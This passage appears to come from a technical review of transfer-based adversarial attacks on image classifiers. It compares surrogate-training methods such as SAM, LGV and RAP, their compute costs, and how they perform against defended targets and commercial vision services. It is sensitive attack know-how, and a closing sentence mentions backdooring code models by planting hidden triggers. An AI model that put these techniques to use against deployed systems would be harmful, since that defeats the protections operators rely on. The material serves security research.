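$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\min_{\|n\|_\infty\le\epsilon_n}L(x+\delta+n,\,y).$$

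At each iteration, RAP takes several small steps that lower the surrogate's loss, computes the gradient at the point it reaches, and applies that gradient to the perturbed image it started from. This is SAM applied to the image instead of the weights, with the signs reversed.

The earlier toy case had a narrow peak of height 10 that fell to zero within 0.5, and a wide peak of height 8 that fell to zero within 4. If $n$ can move the image by 0.3, the loss drops to 4 at the narrow peak but only to 7.4 at the wide one, so the wide peak scores higher under RAP.

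Qin and colleagues treat the target as a slightly altered surrogate, so their reasoning is close to the misalignment hypothesis. They illustrate it with a one-dimensional sketch but don't prove it. They plot the loss along random directions to show that RAP finds flatter regions. This evidence is rather weak because, in a space with so many dimensions, the loss along a random direction is a poor guide to the loss along the worst one, which RAP guards against.

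The effect on transfer is clearer. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255, RAP raised I-FGSM's success rate from 79.2% to 91.5% against DenseNet-121 and from 34.6% to 57.0% against Inception-v3. But with a VGG-16 surrogate and a ResNet-50 target, the rate fell from 53.7% to 53.0%.

Because the surrogate stays the same, its accuracy and learned features can't explain these gains. Studies of flat weights can't rule out those explanations in this way, since changing how a surrogate trains changes the surrogate.

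Gubri and colleagues combined RAP with l-SAM. The table gives average success rates (%) over ten ImageNet targets with ResNet-50 surrogates.

| Attack | SGD, 4/255 | l-SAM, 4/255 | SGD, 8/255 | l-SAM, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 17.8 | 48.8 | 35.4 | 69.0 |
| With momentum | 26.8 | 59.6 | 46.3 | 78.3 |
| With RAP | 26.2 | 56.2 | 42.8 | 74.7 |

At 4/255, RAP adds about eight points to the ordinary surrogate and seven to the l-SAM one. If l-SAM worked mainly by making adversarial examples flat, RAP should have added less on top of it, so the two methods probably help in different ways. But momentum, which doesn't explicitly search for flat regions, did slightly better than RAP in every column. At these budgets, RAP's worst-case search had no visible advantage over momentum, which takes much less computation.

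### A bound that includes slope and curvature

Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, question whether flat adversarial examples must transfer better. They write $D$ for the target's loss minus the surrogate's and bound how large it can be on perturbed images. If $F(x)$ is the probability that the surrogate gives to the true class, then for small perturbations

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\left[D(x+\delta)^2\right]\le{}&\mathbb{E}\left[D(x)^2+C\|\delta\|^2\|\nabla D(x)\|^2\right]\\&+(1+C)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|\delta\|^2\|\nabla\log F(x+\delta)\|^2\right]\\&+2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\delta\|^2\sum_i\left|\partial_i^2\log F(x+\delta)\right|\Big],\end{aligned}$$

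where $C$ is at most 1 and depends on how the images are distributed. The first line measures how much the two networks differ on clean images, including the difference between their loss gradients. The second is about the slope of the surrogate's loss at the perturbed image, and the third is about its curvature.

Fan and colleagues equate flatness with a small slope. They conclude that flatness doesn't guarantee better transfer, because the loss at an image can have a small slope but high curvature. Their example is the function $\sin(x^2)$. At its peak near $x\approx1.25$, the slope is zero and the magnitude of the curvature is about 6.3. At $x\approx0.81$, the slope is about 1.3 and the curvature is zero, so the sum of slope and curvature is about 1.3, compared with 6.3 at the peak.

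The conclusion depends on that narrow definition. Most people would call a peak with high curvature sharp, and by that definition the bound favours flat adversarial examples. The bound also can't show that flatness fails to help, because the gap between the two losses can be small even when its upper limit is high.

The bound is also hard to apply to real attacks. It assumes a small $\|\delta\|^2$, but changing every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by 16/255 gives a squared length of about 590. The step from the bound to the target's loss also contains an error. The paper states that the target's squared loss is at least the surrogate's squared loss minus $K$, where $K$ is the right-hand side of the bound. Suppose the surrogate's loss is 5, the target's is 3 and $K$ is 4. The bound on $D^2$ then holds exactly, but the target's squared loss is 9, which is less than $25 - 4 = 21$. The bound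 does imply that the target's average loss is at least the surrogate's average loss minus $\sqrt K$.

The paper's attack, TPA, penalizes the average size of the gradient at random points around the perturbed image. If the slope is small throughout a region, the curvature there must be small too, so TPA in effect looks for a wide, flat region. With a ResNet-50 surrogate at 16/255, TPA fooled a vision transformer 93.5% of the time, compared with 62.6% for RAP. The paper sets out to question flatness, but this result is good evidence for it in the broader sense. The main comparison leaves out PGN, the closest existing attack, so it's unclear how much the change suggested by the theory improves transfer.

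### Measured curvature at adversarial examples

Long, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization*, measured the curvature directly. At a peak the loss curves downwards, so the trace of its Hessian with respect to the image is negative. Their attack, NHTR, penalizes the negative of the trace, because penalizing a high trace would favour sharper peaks.

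The paper proves that the trace is negative at and near a local maximum. But an attack often stops at the edge of the budget while the loss is still rising, and the proof has little bearing on such images.

They also simplify the trace so much that little of it remains. They keep only the curvature along the gradient direction $v$ and estimate it from the loss at two nearby points. With their chosen settings, the attack maximizes

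$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[0.3\,L(x')+0.35\,L(x'+hv)+0.35\,L(x'-hv)\right],$$

where $x'$ is a random point near the perturbed image and $h$ is a small distance. This is just a weighted average of losses in the neighbourhood. It does favour flat peaks, because averaging lowers a narrow peak more than a wide one, but so does adding random noise to the image.

The next table gives the average size of the negative trace for three attacks on an Inception-v3 surrogate and their average success rate (%) against five other networks at 16/255.

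| Attack | Size of negative trace | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RAP | 12.5 | 53.8 |
| PGN | 9.3 | 64.1 |
| NHTR | 5.2 | 69.7 |

Across the three attacks, flatter adversarial examples transfer better. But three attacks would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and they differ in many ways besides flatness, such as how many nearby points they use. A trace near zero also doesn't necessarily mean the loss is flat, since curvatures of 50 in one direction and −55 in another sum to −5.

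When an attack uses several surrogates, the flatness of each surrogate's loss also matters. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* reports better transfer when the attack finds a separate worst-case movement of the image for each surrogate than when it uses one movement for all of them. Surrogates with different loss landscapes have different weak directions, so a single movement can miss most of those directions.

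The evidence that a flatter loss around the image improves transfer is fairly strong. Several attacks that search for flat regions transfer better from the same surrogate, although none of them changes flatness alone. The evidence for flatness around the weights is weaker, because every method that increases it also changes the function the surrogate computes.

### An experiment to isolate weight flatness

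A first test would need no new training, because Gubri and colleagues have released their surrogates. Anyone could measure the scale-adjusted sharpness of the SGD, SAM and l-SAM networks, with normalized scores. If the l-SAM surrogates were no flatter than the ordinary SAM ones, flatness could not explain why they transfer better.

To isolate the effect of flatness, an experiment would need to vary it in several ways. One could train many copies of a single CIFAR-10 checkpoint, saved just after the first learning rate drop, to the end with the same learning rates and image order. Some copies would use SAM at different radii. Others would minimize the average loss under random weight noise, or add a direct penalty on the Hessian trace. Another group would reverse that penalty to increase sharpness. The comparison should include only copies with similar training loss and test accuracy.

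If flatness causes transfer, attacks made on surrogates with the same scale-adjusted sharpness should transfer about equally well whichever method produced the surrogates, and attacks made on the deliberately sharpened surrogates should transfer worst. If attacks made on SAM surrogates transfer much better than those made on equally flat surrogates from the other methods, SAM must be helping in some way other than through flatness.

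This comparison should not hold input smoothness or gradient similarity fixed, since flat weights might help transfer by improving them. A later comparison should hold both fixed. If sharpness then no longer predicts transfer, flat weights would be one way to get smooth, well-aligned gradients, and an attacker could aim for those directly.

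## One well-trained surrogate or many sampled ones?

LGV and l-SAM each raise an ordinary ResNet-50's average success rate on ImageNet from about 18% to around 50%. LGV uses 40 networks, most of which are poor surrogates individually, while l-SAM uses one good network. If they helped for different reasons, running LGV on an l-SAM network should do much better than either method alone. When Gubri and colleagues tried this with perturbations of up to 4/255, the success rate was 54.7%, barely above the 53.5% for LGV on an ordinary network.

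### What other techniques add to l-SAM

They combined l-SAM with nine techniques, seven of which appear in the table below. Ghost networks randomly change the strength of the surrogate's skip connections. The scaled-copies technique averages the gradient over darker versions of the image, and variance tuning smooths the gradient using nearby images. Nesterov momentum computes the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current image.

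The first two columns of numbers give average success rates (%) over ten targets at 4/255. The last two give the gain over plain I-FGSM, which reaches 17.8% with the SGD surrogate and 48.8% with l-SAM.

| Technique | SGD | l-SAM | Gain on SGD | Gain on l-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 53.5 | 54.7 | 35.7 | 5.9 |
| Ghost networks | 27.8 | 52.8 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Skip-connection weighting | 29.3 | 51.5 | 11.5 | 2.7 |
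| Random resizing | 47.0 | 72.5 | 29.2 | 23.7 |
| Scaled copies | 26.9 | 56.7 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| Variance tuning | 24.9 | 59.4 | 7.1 | 10.6 |
| Nesterov momentum | 22.3 | 46.5 | 4.5 | −2.3 |

The three techniques that change the surrogate network lose most of their benefit when the surrogate is already good. Techniques that vary the image still provide most of their benefit, as do ordinary momentum and RAP. The exception is Nesterov momentum, which makes an l-SAM surrogate slightly worse.

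Combining LGV with l-SAM beats either method alone. But LGV adds 36 points to one surrogate and only 6 to the l-SAM network, so it looks more like a substitute for good training than a complement to it. The small gain isn't due to a ceiling, because random resizing takes the same l-SAM network to 72.5%. Gubri and colleagues instead read the result as a sign that the two methods are complementary, with LGV combining diverse representations and l-SAM training a single generic one.

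Another possibility is that LGV damages the l-SAM network by continuing to train it with plain SGD, which Gubri and colleagues suspect conflicts with SAM training. Damage can't explain the other two small gains, from ghost networks and skip-connection weighting, because neither method changes the trained weights. The benefits of l-SAM and these methods therefore probably overlap somewhat.

The effect of adding LGV also depends on the target. At 2/255, l-SAM averages 25.2% with or without LGV, but adding LGV lowers success by 3 to 7 points against all four ResNet-type targets and raises it by 3 to 8 points against VGG19, DenseNet-201 and the two Inception networks. At 4/255, it raises success from 37.9% to 56.8% against Inception v1, but only from 85.7% to 88.7% against another ResNet-50. So sampling still helps a well-trained surrogate against convolutional networks that don't resemble it.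 It makes almost no difference against the two vision transformers.

### Sampling that makes a good surrogate worse

Zhang and colleagues found that LGV can make a surrogate worse. They ran LGV on ResNet18 surrogates already trained on CIFAR-10, using plain SGD, SAM, or SAM with Jacobian regularization for the extra training. The table gives average success rates (%) over four convolutional targets at 4/255.

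| Starting network | Alone | LGV with SGD | LGV with SAM | LGV with SAM and Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 76.0 | 70.4 | 80.6 | 81.7 |
| SAM and Jacobian | 80.5 | 74.1 | 81.9 | 83.2 |

Collecting models with SGD lowered success for both starting networks against every target, at both 4/255 and 8/255, in targeted and untargeted attacks. Success dropped most for targeted attacks at 8/255, where the SAM surrogate's average success rate fell from 79.3% to 67.8%. Collecting models with SAM raised success in 31 of the same 32 comparisons. Some of these differences are no larger than the spread between training runs, but their direction is very consistent.

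Zhang and colleagues conclude that SAM finds a basin whose networks make good surrogates, and that SGD at a high learning rate leaves it. They infer that the quality of the networks matters more than covering a wide region of weights, since one good network can outperform a set of poor ones.

In their results, LGV also seems to partly erase the effects of a network's earlier training. In targeted attacks on DenseNet121 at 4/255, the ordinary surrogate succeeded 36.4% of the time and the SAM surrogate 55.8%. After LGV with SGD, the rates were 53.4% and 51.3%, so the gap shrank from 19 points to 2. The erasure isn't complete, because the network trained with both SAM and Jacobian regularization still reached 60.2%.

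Further training can also make up for a weaker starting network. An ordinary network that continued training with SAM produced a set of models that averaged 79.6% in untargeted attacks, almost as good as the set that started from a SAM network (80.6%). Fenaux and colleagues saw something similar when LGV turned a robust network, normally a poor surrogate, into a good one.

### Reconciling the two results

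If LGV with SGD brings different starting networks to roughly the same success rate, it will help those that start below that rate and hurt those that start above it. On ImageNet at 4/255, this shared rate seems to be about 54%, since LGV reaches 53.5% from an ordinary network and 54.7% from an l-SAM one. The l-SAM network starts lower, at 48.8%, and LGV improves it. At 2/255, the l-SAM network starts almost exactly at the shared rate, and LGV doesn't improve it. On CIFAR-10, the SAM surrogates start above the shared rate for that dataset, and LGV makes them worse.

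This is only a plausible reading, because the experiments differ in many ways. Zhang and colleagues used a smaller network, a SAM radius of 0.1 and four convolutional targets, while Gubri and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a radius of at least 0.3 and ten targets that included transformers. If it is right, LGV around an l-SAM network should work clearly better when the extra training also uses SAM, which someone could check on ImageNet.

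That prediction has some indirect support. The attack in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* samples networks after fine-tuning with a SAM-like step. In its follow-up paper, adding this step alone raised success.

Sampling can therefore improve on a well-trained surrogate, but on CIFAR-10 the gain is only about three to five points, even when the extra training is as much as the original. Zhang and colleagues gained as much by changing the attack. The single SAM surrogate averaged 81.0% with momentum and 83.3% with momentum and random resizing, which is better than any of the sets of models collected around it.

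### Sampling across architectures

Networks collected around one ResNet-50 are all still ResNet-50s. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) argues that an attacker should sample around several different kinds of network and also look for flat adversarial examples. It supports this with a bound on how badly an attack fails. For a perturbed image $x'$, the bound has the form

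$$R_t(x')\le\max_{\|e\|\le\rho}R_s(x'+e)+\frac{1}{c_1}D+c_2r+\varepsilon_K.$$

Here $R_t$ is the attack's average failure over possible targets, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $R_s$ is its average failure over the attacker's $K$ surrogates. The maximum is small when the attack still works after the worst small change $e$ to the image, so flatness helps keep it small. $D$ measures how differently surrogates and targets respond to perturbations whose failure on the surrogates is at most $r$. The last term, $\varepsilon_K$, accounts for using only $K$ surrogates, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants.

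In the simplest version, $D$ is the largest difference between the two average failures, $c_1$ can be 1 and the term with $r$ disappears. If an attack's worst failure near the image is 0.1 on the surrogates and $D$ is 0.3, its failure on the targets is at most $0.4 + \varepsilon_K$. This bound nearly restates the problem, because $D$ measures how badly attacks transfer. An attacker who can't see the target also can't compute $D$.

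The last term is also very large. With 200 surrogates, images of 299 by 299 pixels and a neighbourhood as large as the perturbation budget, $\varepsilon_K$ is about 15, although failure can't exceed 1. Bringing it down to 1 would take about 47,000 surrogates. The bound gives a reason to want both flatness and variety but doesn't show how much either helps.

The paper's attack, DRAP, starts from five pretrained networks: two ordinary convolutional networks, an ordinary vision transformer, and adversarially trained versions of both types. Much like LGV, it fine-tunes each network and saves the weights once per epoch for 40 epochs, which gives 200 surrogates. The attack then uses the surrogates one at a time. In its later steps, it finds the worst movement of the image for each surrogate before updating the perturbation.

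The next table gives average success rates (%) against ordinarily trained ImageNet targets at 4/255. SIA applies random transformations to different regions of the image.

| Attack | Surrogates | Convolutional targets | Transformer-like targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 5 | 40.4 | 13.1 |
| RAP | 5 | 45.2 | 19.5 |
| SIA | 5 | 82.9 | 49.2 |
| DRAP | 200 | 80.3 | 42.6 |

DRAP does far better than RAP, the attack it extends, but it has forty times as many surrogates. The paper reports that flatness and variety both contribute to DRAP's success. But SIA beats it on both groups without any extra training. DRAP has an advantage against some robust targets. Against an adversarially trained WideResNet-50, for example, it succeeded 34.3% of the time, compared with 23.1% for SIA and 32.5% for the best of the other attacks.

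As with l-SAM and random resizing, varying the image seems to provide much of what an attacker would otherwise get from more networks.

### What the attacker pays

Training takes most of the compute unless the attacker has a very large number of images. One ImageNet epoch takes about 1.28 million forward and backward passes, one for each training image, and SAM doubles that.

| Surrogate | Training | Passes (millions) |
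|---|---|---|
| LGV, from a finished network | 10 epochs | 13 |
| Bayesian fine-tuning, from a finished network | 10 epochs, two gradients | 26 |
| One SGD network | 90 epochs | 115 |
| One l-SAM network | 90 epochs, two gradients | 231 |
| cSGLD samples | 225 epochs | 288 |
| Five independent networks | 5 × 130 epochs | 833 |
| Fifteen independent networks | 15 × 130 epochs | 2,498 |

The figure for Bayesian fine-tuning assumes ten epochs, the length used in the follow-up paper. DRAP's 200 epochs of fine-tuning would take 256 million passes even at one pass per image, and adversarial training needs several.

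Training independent networks takes the most compute, but it doesn't erase good training, because each network can use SAM from start to finish. Three l-SAM networks would take 692 million passes, fewer than the five SGD networks in the table. Compared with running LGV on one of them, attacking all three together would be a cleaner test of whether variety helps well-trained surrogates.

Suppose an attacker can run 250 million passes and wants to perturb 1,000 ImageNet images at 4/255. A 50-step attack on all the images takes 50,000 passes, which leaves nearly all of the 250 million for training. The table lists some of the options and their average success rates (%) against Gubri and colleagues' ten targets, assuming that a downloaded network is as good as the SGD network they trained.

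| Plan | Passes (millions) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Download a network, random resizing | under 1 | 47.0 |
| Download a network, LGV | 13 | 53.5 |
| Train an SGD network, LGV | 128 | 53.5 |
| Train an l-SAM network, plain attack | 231 | 48.8 |
| Train an l-SAM network, LGV | 243 | 54.7 |
| Train an l-SAM network, random resizing | 231 | 72.5 |

For a plain attack, LGV with a downloaded network does better than l-SAM and uses about one-eighteenth of the computation. Training an l-SAM network becomes worthwhile when the attack also resizes the image.

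The table doesn't include the most interesting competitor, LGV with random resizing. In the original LGV experiments, adding both momentum and resizing raised LGV's success rate against Inception v3 to 45.4%. An l-SAM surrogate with resizing alone reached 64.2% against the same architecture. These figures come from different experiments, but LGV on its own had similar success rates in both (25.3% and 28.8%), so the single well-trained network would probably still outperform LGV with resizing.

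The number of images matters for attacks that draw many networks at each step. The follow-up Bayesian attack uses 1,250 passes per image instead of 50, which comes to only 1.25 million passes for 1,000 images. Beyond about 190,000 images, the extra passes alone would take more compute than training an l-SAM network from scratch.

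## How far the gains reach beyond the standard test

Attacks made with an l-SAM surrogate and random resizing succeed 72.5% of the time on ImageNet, but that figure counts any wrong answer as a success, and the targets are undefended networks trained on the same images as the surrogate. An attacker may want one particular wrong answer, face a network built to resist attacks, or know nothing about the target's training data. There is less evidence for these cases, and some of the published success rates are misleading.

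### Targeted attacks

According to *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a targeted perturbation must carry features of the chosen class, whereas an untargeted attack can succeed with perturbations in many directions, even random ones, if the target model is sensitive to small changes.

Wang and colleagues ran untargeted and targeted versions of several attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50, using 10 steps for untargeted attacks, 300 for targeted ones, and a perturbation limit of 16/255 for both. The table gives success rates (%) for four attacks that transform the image between steps.

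| Attack | VGG-16, any error | VGG-16, chosen class | ViT, any error | ViT, chosen class | Adversarially trained, any error | Adversarially trained, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSR | 96.8 | 27.2 | 54.3 | 4.4 | 44.8 | 0.0 |
| DeCoWA | 98.7 | 20.7 | 59.8 | 7.2 | 50.5 | 0.1 |
| L2T | 95.1 | 80.5 | 63.2 | 41.5 | 48.6 | 0.2 |
| OPS | 98.8 | 19.7 | 90.6 | 13.0 | 60.9 | 45.2 |

The four attacks' success rates against VGG-16 span at most four percentage points when any misclassification counts as a success, but more than sixty when the model must predict the attacker's chosen class.

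The best evidence that surrogate training helps with targeted attacks comes from CIFAR-10, where Zhang and colleagues raised targeted success against DenseNet121 from 36% to 56% by training the surrogate with SAM. Luck can't explain that result, because targeted success could not exceed about 11% if misclassified images landed at random on the nine wrong classes. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon also developed slight adversarial training with targeted attacks in mind.

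It is harder to say how SAM would affect targeted attacks on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Zhao and colleagues found that two momentum attacks on an ordinary surrogate never reached 3% targeted success there, and a third averaged 9.4%. Gubri and colleagues tested early stopping and l-SAM only with untargeted attacks.

### Defended targets

Zhao and colleagues tested 23 attacks against 11 defences on ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 16/255. They mention early stopping as a way to get a smoother surrogate but did not test it, and the 23 attacks did not include SAM or LGV. They did test other ways of training the surrogate. The table compares four ResNet-50 surrogates, one of which learned from another network's soft labels, and gives each target's error rate (%). DiffPure adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model. PubDef is a network trained to resist transfer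 attacks from 24 public models.

| Surrogate | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B | Adversarially trained | DiffPure | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0 | 5.3 | 22.2 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Ordinary | 79.6 | 21.2 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 48.7 |
| Soft labels | 95.7 | 27.3 | 22.7 | 14.9 | 74.6 |
| Adversarially trained, limit on total length | 99.1 | 63.1 | 24.8 | 43.8 | 93.9 |
| Adversarially trained, limit on each pixel | 77.7 | 73.3 | 62.0 | 69.4 | 62.7 |

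The first row matters most for interpreting the others. Zhao and colleagues selected images that four ordinary convolutional networks classify correctly, but the adversarially trained target misclassifies 22.2% of them without any attack. The ordinary surrogate's 22.1% success rate against that target is therefore no evidence that the attack worked.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues probably has the same problem. Its tables include no results for clean images, but even the weakest attacks score 38% to 40% against its adversarially trained network. The targeted results are consistent with this. A network's existing mistakes rarely match the attacker's chosen class, and three of the four attacks above drop from about 45% or 50% to almost zero when targeted.

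The best surrogate also depends on the target. The last surrogate in the table is slightly worse than an ordinary one against DenseNet-121 but far better against the adversarially trained network and DiffPure. An attacker who expects a robust target should probably use a robust surrogate, but not necessarily the most robust one, because Fenaux and colleagues found that a surrogate's robustness predicts transfer poorly.

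PubDef's designers tested it at a budget of 4/255, a quarter of the one used here, so its high error rates don't show that it fails in its intended use.

For weight sampling, the most useful figures come from Wang and colleagues, again at 16/255. The first column of numbers gives the average success rate (%) on four transformers. Randomized smoothing classifies noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate to make its image gradients follow the distribution of real images in each class.

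| Method | Transformers | Adversarially trained | Randomized smoothing | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate, momentum | 22.8 | 40.6 | 27.4 | 13.3 |
| LGV | 44.6 | 44.6 | 32.7 | 18.0 |
| Bayesian fine-tuning | 71.0 | 48.6 | 36.7 | 24.8 |
| AWT | 74.5 | 50.5 | 44.9 | 49.2 |
| DRA | 82.0 | 70.8 | 85.7 | 75.3 |

LGV nearly doubles the success rate against transformers but adds only four to five percentage points against these three defences. The true gain may be even smaller, because Wang and colleagues say that the group of attacks including LGV and Bayesian fine-tuning uses four surrogate architectures, while the ordinary attack uses one. LGV's weak results don't reflect a general limit on surrogate training, since DRA shows that changing the surrogate's weights can raise success rates much more against defended targets.

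*Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* reports that attacks using its fine-tuned, sampled surrogate beat every competing attack against four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Their success rate was 29.25% against randomized smoothing, compared with an average of 91.3% against ordinary convolutional targets.

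### Other training data and commercial services

Zhang and colleagues also attacked targets trained on altered versions of the surrogate's data, for example with Mixup or Cutmix, and report that the results support the same conclusions about smoothness and gradient similarity. Training the surrogate with the target's augmentation does not reliably improve transfer, since their Mixup surrogate did worse than an ordinary one against a Mixup target.

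Augmented copies of the same photographs are still a mild change. Zhao and colleagues note that few researchers have studied transfer between datasets, and they don't study it either. The experiment with a surrogate trained on images from a diffusion model comes closer to that kind of transfer. Early checkpoints worked best there too, though the generated images still had to represent the target's classes.

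Commercial services are a harder test because the attacker knows neither the training data nor the architecture. Zhang and colleagues tried surrogates that combine SAM with input regularization on three commercial platforms and found them effective there too. They disagree with an earlier large-scale study of real services, which found no strong link between transfer and either adversarial training or data augmentation. That study concluded that the properties of a surrogate interact so chaotically that an attacker can only proceed by trial and error.

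Zhao and colleagues tested Google Cloud Vision with 100 images per attack. All their modified surrogates had higher success rates than the ordinary one. But with so few images, each rate has a margin of error of about ten points, and some of the gains were smaller than that. They also counted any change in the service's top label as a success, which would include a change from one reasonable label to another, so the rates may overstate how often the service was wrong.

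### Choosing a surrogate without the test targets

Picking a checkpoint or a SAM radius by its success against the test targets amounts to querying those targets. It also inflates the reported success rate, even if every candidate is equally good. Suppose 50 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 20%, and a researcher measures each one on its own 1,000 images. The measured rates will have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and the highest will be nearly 3 points too high on average. Using the same images for every checkpoint and averaging over several targets reduce the bias. But on ImageNet, early stopping gains only about two points at 4/255, so even a modest bias would matter.

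Gubri and colleagues avoid this by using separate validation images and targets to select the epoch, which was 54 on CIFAR-10 and 66 on ImageNet. For SAM, they also used separate surrogates, choosing the radius on CIFAR-10 with one set and reporting results from three newly trained ones. They then used the same radius on ImageNet without retuning it.

The validation targets are still similar to the test targets. On CIFAR-10, the validation targets include another ResNet-50 and a VGG16, while the test targets include a ResNet-50 and a VGG19. On ImageNet, both sets contain a ViT-B and a Swin transformer, in different versions. The procedure therefore shows that the choice carries over to new networks from familiar families, but not that it would carry over when an attacker faces an unknown design.

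Neither accuracy nor output similarity, the obvious criteria for choosing a surrogate without any targets, works. Zhao and colleagues tested IAA, which smooths a ResNet-50's activation functions, rescales its skip connections and tunes both for transfer. It raised success against DenseNet-121 from 79.6% to 99.5%. Yet the modified network classified only 34.9% of the clean test images correctly, and its output features were less like DenseNet-121's than the ordinary network's were.

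### Budgets and baselines

The perturbation budget can change which surrogate looks best. The table gives average success rates (%) over nine CIFAR-10 targets, calculated from the per-target results of Gubri and colleagues.

| Budget | SGD, finished | SGD, early stopping | Slight adversarial training | l-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 19.8 | 47.5 |
| 4/255 | 57.4 | 71.0 | 63.7 | 86.3 |
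| 8/255 | 84.4 | 96.1 | 95.2 | 99.0 |

At 8/255, the three alternatives to finished SGD are within four points of each other because all of them are close to 100%. A test at 8/255 alone would not have shown that they are 28 points apart at 2/255, or that slight adversarial training does worse there than finished SGD.

A small budget isn't always more informative, though. In Gubri and colleagues' comparison, attacks from every surrogate succeed less than 5% of the time against ImageNet's ViT-B-16 at a budget of 2/255. Surrogates are best compared at a budget where most success rates are well away from 0 and 100%, which is a good reason to report results at several budgets.

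*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* argues that large distortions and an easy goal both make transfer look better than it is, so it tightens the usual test. It first requires the attack to make the model predict a chosen class within a distortion limit of 16/255, then repeats this targeted test at 4/255, which it describes as an overly strict stress test.

Two attacks with the same budget can distort an image by different amounts, because the budget limits only the largest change. With a budget of 16, the image-quality scores in Zhao and colleagues imply a typical change of about 10 levels per pixel value for the ordinary surrogate and 15 for the surrogate adversarially trained with a limit on each pixel. Part of the latter's advantage against robust targets may therefore come from using more of the budget. The soft-label surrogate gains 16 points against DenseNet-121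 with almost no extra distortion. These data don't show whether the gains from early checkpoints and SAM surrogates come with extra distortion.

The choice of baseline matters too. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, recommend comparing a new method with others of the same kind, under equal settings. In their follow-up, variance tuning with 20 noisy copies of the image beats random resizing with a single copy, 68.6% to 65.4%, but resizing reaches 76.5% when it also gets 20 copies, so the apparent progress came from the number of copies.

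The number of steps can mislead in the same way. In their tests, momentum attacks peaked within about 10 steps and sometimes got worse afterwards, while most other iterative attacks needed around 50. They chose these settings using some of the same targets they later report, which is the leak described above. The bias is probably small, though, because the settings are coarse and shared across whole categories.

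The relevant baselines for a surrogate training method are other ways to train a surrogate. Gubri and colleagues use such baselines, comparing l-SAM with early stopping, SWA and slight adversarial training. The main ImageNet comparison in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* is less informative because only one of its eight baselines, LGV, retrains the surrogate, and because it omits SAM, which the method's own fine-tuning step closely resembles.

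Shared code makes fair comparisons easier. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) implements more than 30 attacks in one benchmark and treats surrogate training as its own category.

### Transformer surrogates and other kinds of data

Most of the evidence for early stopping and SAM comes from convolutional surrogates, and Gubri and colleagues use only ResNets. Vision transformers can be useful surrogates too. In tests by Wang and colleagues, ten attacks designed for them fooled VGG-16 between 66% and 90% of the time. But these attacks mostly change how signals or gradients pass through an already trained transformer. Only one of the ten uses weights trained for the attack, and none uses early stopping, SAM or weight sampling.

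Zhang and colleagues studied transformer surrogates and suggested that their default training may limit their transfer, whereas others had blamed weak attacks. This explanation is plausible because common recipes for training transformers rely heavily on Mixup, Cutmix and label smoothing, all of which made convolutional surrogates worse. If it is right, a transformer trained with less of these techniques should transfer better, even if it is less accurate.

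DRAP also collects weights from transformers, but it always attacks them together with convolutional networks, so its results don't show how much the transformers gain from collecting weights.

Early stopping is hard to apply to large pretrained encoders such as CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, because few attackers could repeat the training and intermediate checkpoints may not be public. LGV and Bayesian fine-tuning would be easier to apply because they start from finished weights, which anyone can download. However, the experiments described above applied them to ordinary image classifiers, and a few epochs at a high learning rate might erase much of what makes a large encoder different.

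Outside images, there are only scattered results. Demontis and colleagues' tests, which included Android malware, agree with the case for smoothness. The 2026 work on code models trains its surrogate with SAM, but for a backdoor attack, which plants a hidden trigger during the target's training instead of perturbing inputs afterwards. Program code and text also consist of discrete symbols, so an attacker can't change them by very small amounts, as with pixel values. Researchers would need to redefine input smoothness for code and text before they could test whether it explains transfer.
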